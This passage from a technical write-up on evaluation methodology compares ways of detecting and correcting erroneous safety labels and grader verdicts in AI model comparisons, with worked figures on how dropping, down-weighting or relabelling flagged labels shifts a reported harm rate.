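| HaluEval | 4,000 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 5,617 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 83 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 40 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Ranking verdicts by even a simple measure of uncertainty gives most of the benefit, and SCUR adds a little more. SCUR was also better than the simpler measures at finding errors among verdicts on which at least 80% of the graders agreed. But nearly one in five of the "safest" Chatbot Arena verdicts was still wrong, so a low score doesn't justify skipping the random sample. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when graders share a bias. For example, if eight of nine graders confidently underrate every response that opens with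 an apology, whatever the order or instructions, all the warning signs may be absent.

### Dropping, down-weighting or relabelling

After flagging suspicious labels, an evaluator can drop them, give them less weight or have people relabel them. This choice can change the result more than the original errors did.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 responses, 500 are harmful. Raters mark 100 of the harmful responses safe and 200 harmless ones unsafe, so they report a harm rate of 6% when the true rate is 5%. A detection method flags 400 of the raters' labels. Of these, 220 are wrong (70 harmful responses marked safe and 150 harmless ones marked unsafe) and 180 are correct, including 140 for harmful responses.

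| Treatment of the 400 flagged labels | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 6.0% |
| Drop them | 3.2% |
| Give them half weight | 4.6% |
| Reverse them automatically | 4.2% |
| Relabel them carefully | 5.2% |
| True rate | 5.0% |

Dropping the flagged labels does the most damage here, even though more than half the flags are correct. Harm is rare, so an "unsafe" label is more likely to look out of place, and 290 of the 400 flagged labels are "unsafe". Dropping them removes real cases of harm along with the false alarms. The bias can also differ between models. Dorner and colleagues make this point about letting graders abstain when unsure, because skipping those items distorts the comparison if abstention is related to how well a model performs. In a comparison graph, dropping labels can also remove one of the few links between two groups of items.

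Down-weighting suspect labels gives a result between leaving them alone and dropping them. Some weight would give exactly 5%, but finding that weight requires already knowing the answer. Down-weighting makes sense as a temporary measure when nobody can reread the labels, because it limits the error any single label can cause. Huber's loss does this automatically for comparisons.

Relabelling comes closest, but it leaves the 30 missed harms and 50 false alarms that the method didn't flag. It can also favour one model if the method mostly flags errors that count against that model, as happened when Nahum and colleagues' experts reviewed only labels that a panel including GPT-4 had disputed.

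The remedy is to relabel the flagged items and a random sample of the rest. Relabeling 480 of the 9,600 unflagged items, or one in 20, and counting each error found 20 times would, on average, bring the estimate to exactly 5%. But with a sample that small, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, twice the bias the sample is meant to remove. A sample of that size is therefore better for catching a large hidden error than for making a small correction.

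### Testing the whole procedure

Chatzi and colleagues' experiment shows that a few human comparisons can improve a ranking, but it used general chat preferences with no deliberate corruption. CURATRON's experiments included deliberate corruption, but no safety comparisons or trusted sample. Neither study shows how well detection, relabelling and correction together would recover a safety ranking from labels with known errors.

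An evaluator can test this on a modest scale. With ten models and 20 comparisons per pair, careful readers would have to check 900 safety comparisons to establish a reference ranking. The evaluator would then corrupt copies of the data in different ways, such as flipping 10% of the labels at random, relabelling all 180 comparisons that involve one model so that it always wins, or favouring every response that opens with an apology. The test should also include an uncorrupted copy, to measure how much damage the cleaning does to sound data.

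Each run should give the procedure a small random part of the checked labels as its trusted sample and use the rest to score the result. Running it again without the trusted sample would show how much the extra reading improves the result. Outlier detection will probably catch most of the random flips by itself, so trusted labels will probably help most in the runs with the rewritten model and the apology bias.
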